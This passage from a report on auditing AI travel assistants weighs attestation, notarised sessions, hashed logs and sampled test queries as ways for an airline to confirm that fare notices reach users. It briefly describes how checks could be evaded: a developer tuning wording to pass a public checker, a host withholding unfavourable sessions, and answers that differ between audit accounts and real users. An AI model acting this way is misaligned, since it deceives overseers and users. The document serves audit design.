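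The attestation includes a hash of the user's input and the response, so the user can tell whether someone changed the response afterwards. Verification detected all 210 simulated attempts to alter the check, the attestation or the response. The protected system took 25% to 38% longer to run the checks and generate responses. It also needed a larger server, which cost 18.5 times as much per hour as the ordinary one.

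A host could use this method to prove that it ran a program that compares prices and searches for required notices, but the proof would be only as useful as the program. One check that Jin and colleagues ran, an automated fact-checker, missed 19% of the false answers in their test. Because the check is public, a dishonest developer can also look for wording that gets past it.

The user also has to know what the attested code does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that if the code is private, the attestation shows that a program ran but not that the program was trustworthy. The survey describes a possible remedy in which a model inspects the code inside protected hardware and the hardware ties the model's report to the code's hash.

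*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes notarised web sessions, which need no special hardware and no changes to the website. A client and an independent notary jointly operate one end of a secure connection to a server. Neither can complete the connection alone, but only the client can read the contents. The notary then signs a commitment to the record, and the client can reveal selected parts of the record.

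With this method, a host could prove what an airline's server returned even if the airline signed nothing. In principle, a traveller could also prove to the airline what the assistant's website sent, while revealing only the part about the fare.

Grigor and colleagues tested the method on direct connections to five models. The first message took about 15% to 80% longer than usual, and the 32nd took roughly two to eight times as long. The public notary they used accepted at most 16 KB of incoming data per session. The tool results in Kate and colleagues' tests averaged at least 24,000 characters, so many would have exceeded that limit. The method also depends on an honest notary, and a host could still withhold sessions that made it look bad.

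### Contracts, logs and private answers

A contract could give the airline access to a sample of the host's logs. The airline should choose the sample from its own records of calls, so the host can't select its best answers. The contract could also require the host to send the airline a hash of every answer when it is shown. If the airline later asked for 100 of those answers, any that the host had rewritten wouldn't match their hashes. The airline would still have to trust that the host had hashed the text it displayed.

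A hash doesn't always keep an answer secret. Guan warns that someone can guess a short, predictable text by hashing likely versions until one produces the same hash. The airline knows its own fares and notices, so it might well guess an answer this way. The host can prevent this by adding a long random number to each answer before hashing it, and revealing the number only if the airline selects that answer.

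Log access creates a larger privacy problem. An answer about a flight may contain rival airlines' fares, the traveller's budget or the reason for the trip, such as hospital treatment. The Model Context Protocol keeps this information from tool providers, and sending them full answers would undo that protection. For the same reason, Xing and colleagues reject public logs for conversations. Figuera's receipts are encrypted, but the public log still shows which service signed each one, and receipts from the same access token share a code that links them.

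*Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes using a zero-knowledge proof to show that a server's response contained certain fields without revealing the underlying data. To reveal less, a host might use a similar proof to show only that an answer included the baggage notice. But the airline then couldn't see whether the sentence above the notice said "you won't pay anything extra". A better compromise would probably be for an independent auditor to read the full answers, with the travellers' consent, and give the airline only the totals.

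### An audit with test queries

The airline can avoid most of these problems by asking the questions itself. Its staff can search for fares through the assistant, save the answers and match them to calls in the airline's records, using unusual routes and dates to identify each call. The airline then has the final text and knows which call it came from, without relying on the host's report. This also tests the relay better than the published price audits did, because they compared answers with web pages instead of tool results.

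Suppose a share p of answers drops the notice. The chance that n independent queries will include at least one such answer is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5%, the chance that all 59 answers in a sample will contain the notice is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. The airline therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. Rarer failures need much larger samples:

| Share of answers that drop the notice | Queries for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
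|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If all 59 answers contain the notice, the airline has good evidence that the failure rate is below 5%, but not that it is zero. Measuring the rate takes more queries than detecting a failure. If three of the 59 answers dropped the notice, the observed rate would be 5.1%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 14%. The airline would then have only weak evidence that a host had broken a contract allowing failures in up to 2% of answers.

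The calculation assumes the queries are independent and represent real use. Asking the same question 59 times doesn't meet those conditions, because the assistant may always include the notice for that question but always drop it for another. The airline should vary the routes, wording and length of conversation, ideally in the same proportions as travellers' real queries.

The test software can also record the page incorrectly. If it saves the page too early, it could record a notice as missing when the notice appears a second later. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of how commercial assistants use their memory of users, found that Gemini's answers appeared gradually on the page, so the audit's software read the text up to five times, until two readings in a row matched.

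### Why real users may see different answers

Auditors often test a model through its API, the connection that developers use, because it is easier to automate than a chat website. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts through the API and the chat website to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. The API answers were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average, and answers to the same prompt agreed with each other slightly more often. Changing the API's instructions and settings did not reliably close the gap.

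The researchers couldn't confirm that both routes used exactly the same model. They also turned off tools where they could, so the 3.4 points don't measure relay errors. But the result is a good reason for an airline to test the product travellers use.

Even on the right website, the assistant may respond differently to a new account than to a traveller's own. Wang and colleagues turned off memory and chat history to make their comparison fair, but many users leave them on. For example, a traveller who once told the assistant to stop repeating baggage warnings may never see the notice again. The company may also send some accounts to a different model or include them in an experiment.

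Suppose a quarter of users have asked for short answers, and the assistant drops the notice from 20% of those users' answers but never from anyone else's. If all users ask equally often, the overall failure rate is 5%, but auditors who used only new accounts would find no failures, whether they sent 59 queries or 5,900.

An airline can partly solve this with test accounts that have histories. *FORGETMENOT* used invented accounts, with manual logins and automated tests, because the APIs lacked the long-term memory it studied. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes agents that play users with set profiles. Researchers can change one attribute, such as age, and keep the agent's behaviour the same to see whether that attribute affects what the user receives. The airline would most usefully compare accounts that differ only in a saved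 request for short answers.

The number of accounts matters as well as the number of queries. If the notice depends on an account's settings, 59 queries from one account are weak evidence of what other accounts show. Results also go out of date because companies often update models without announcing it, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out. An airline that can run 600 queries a year would probably learn more from running 50 a month, spread over many accounts, than from running them all at once.
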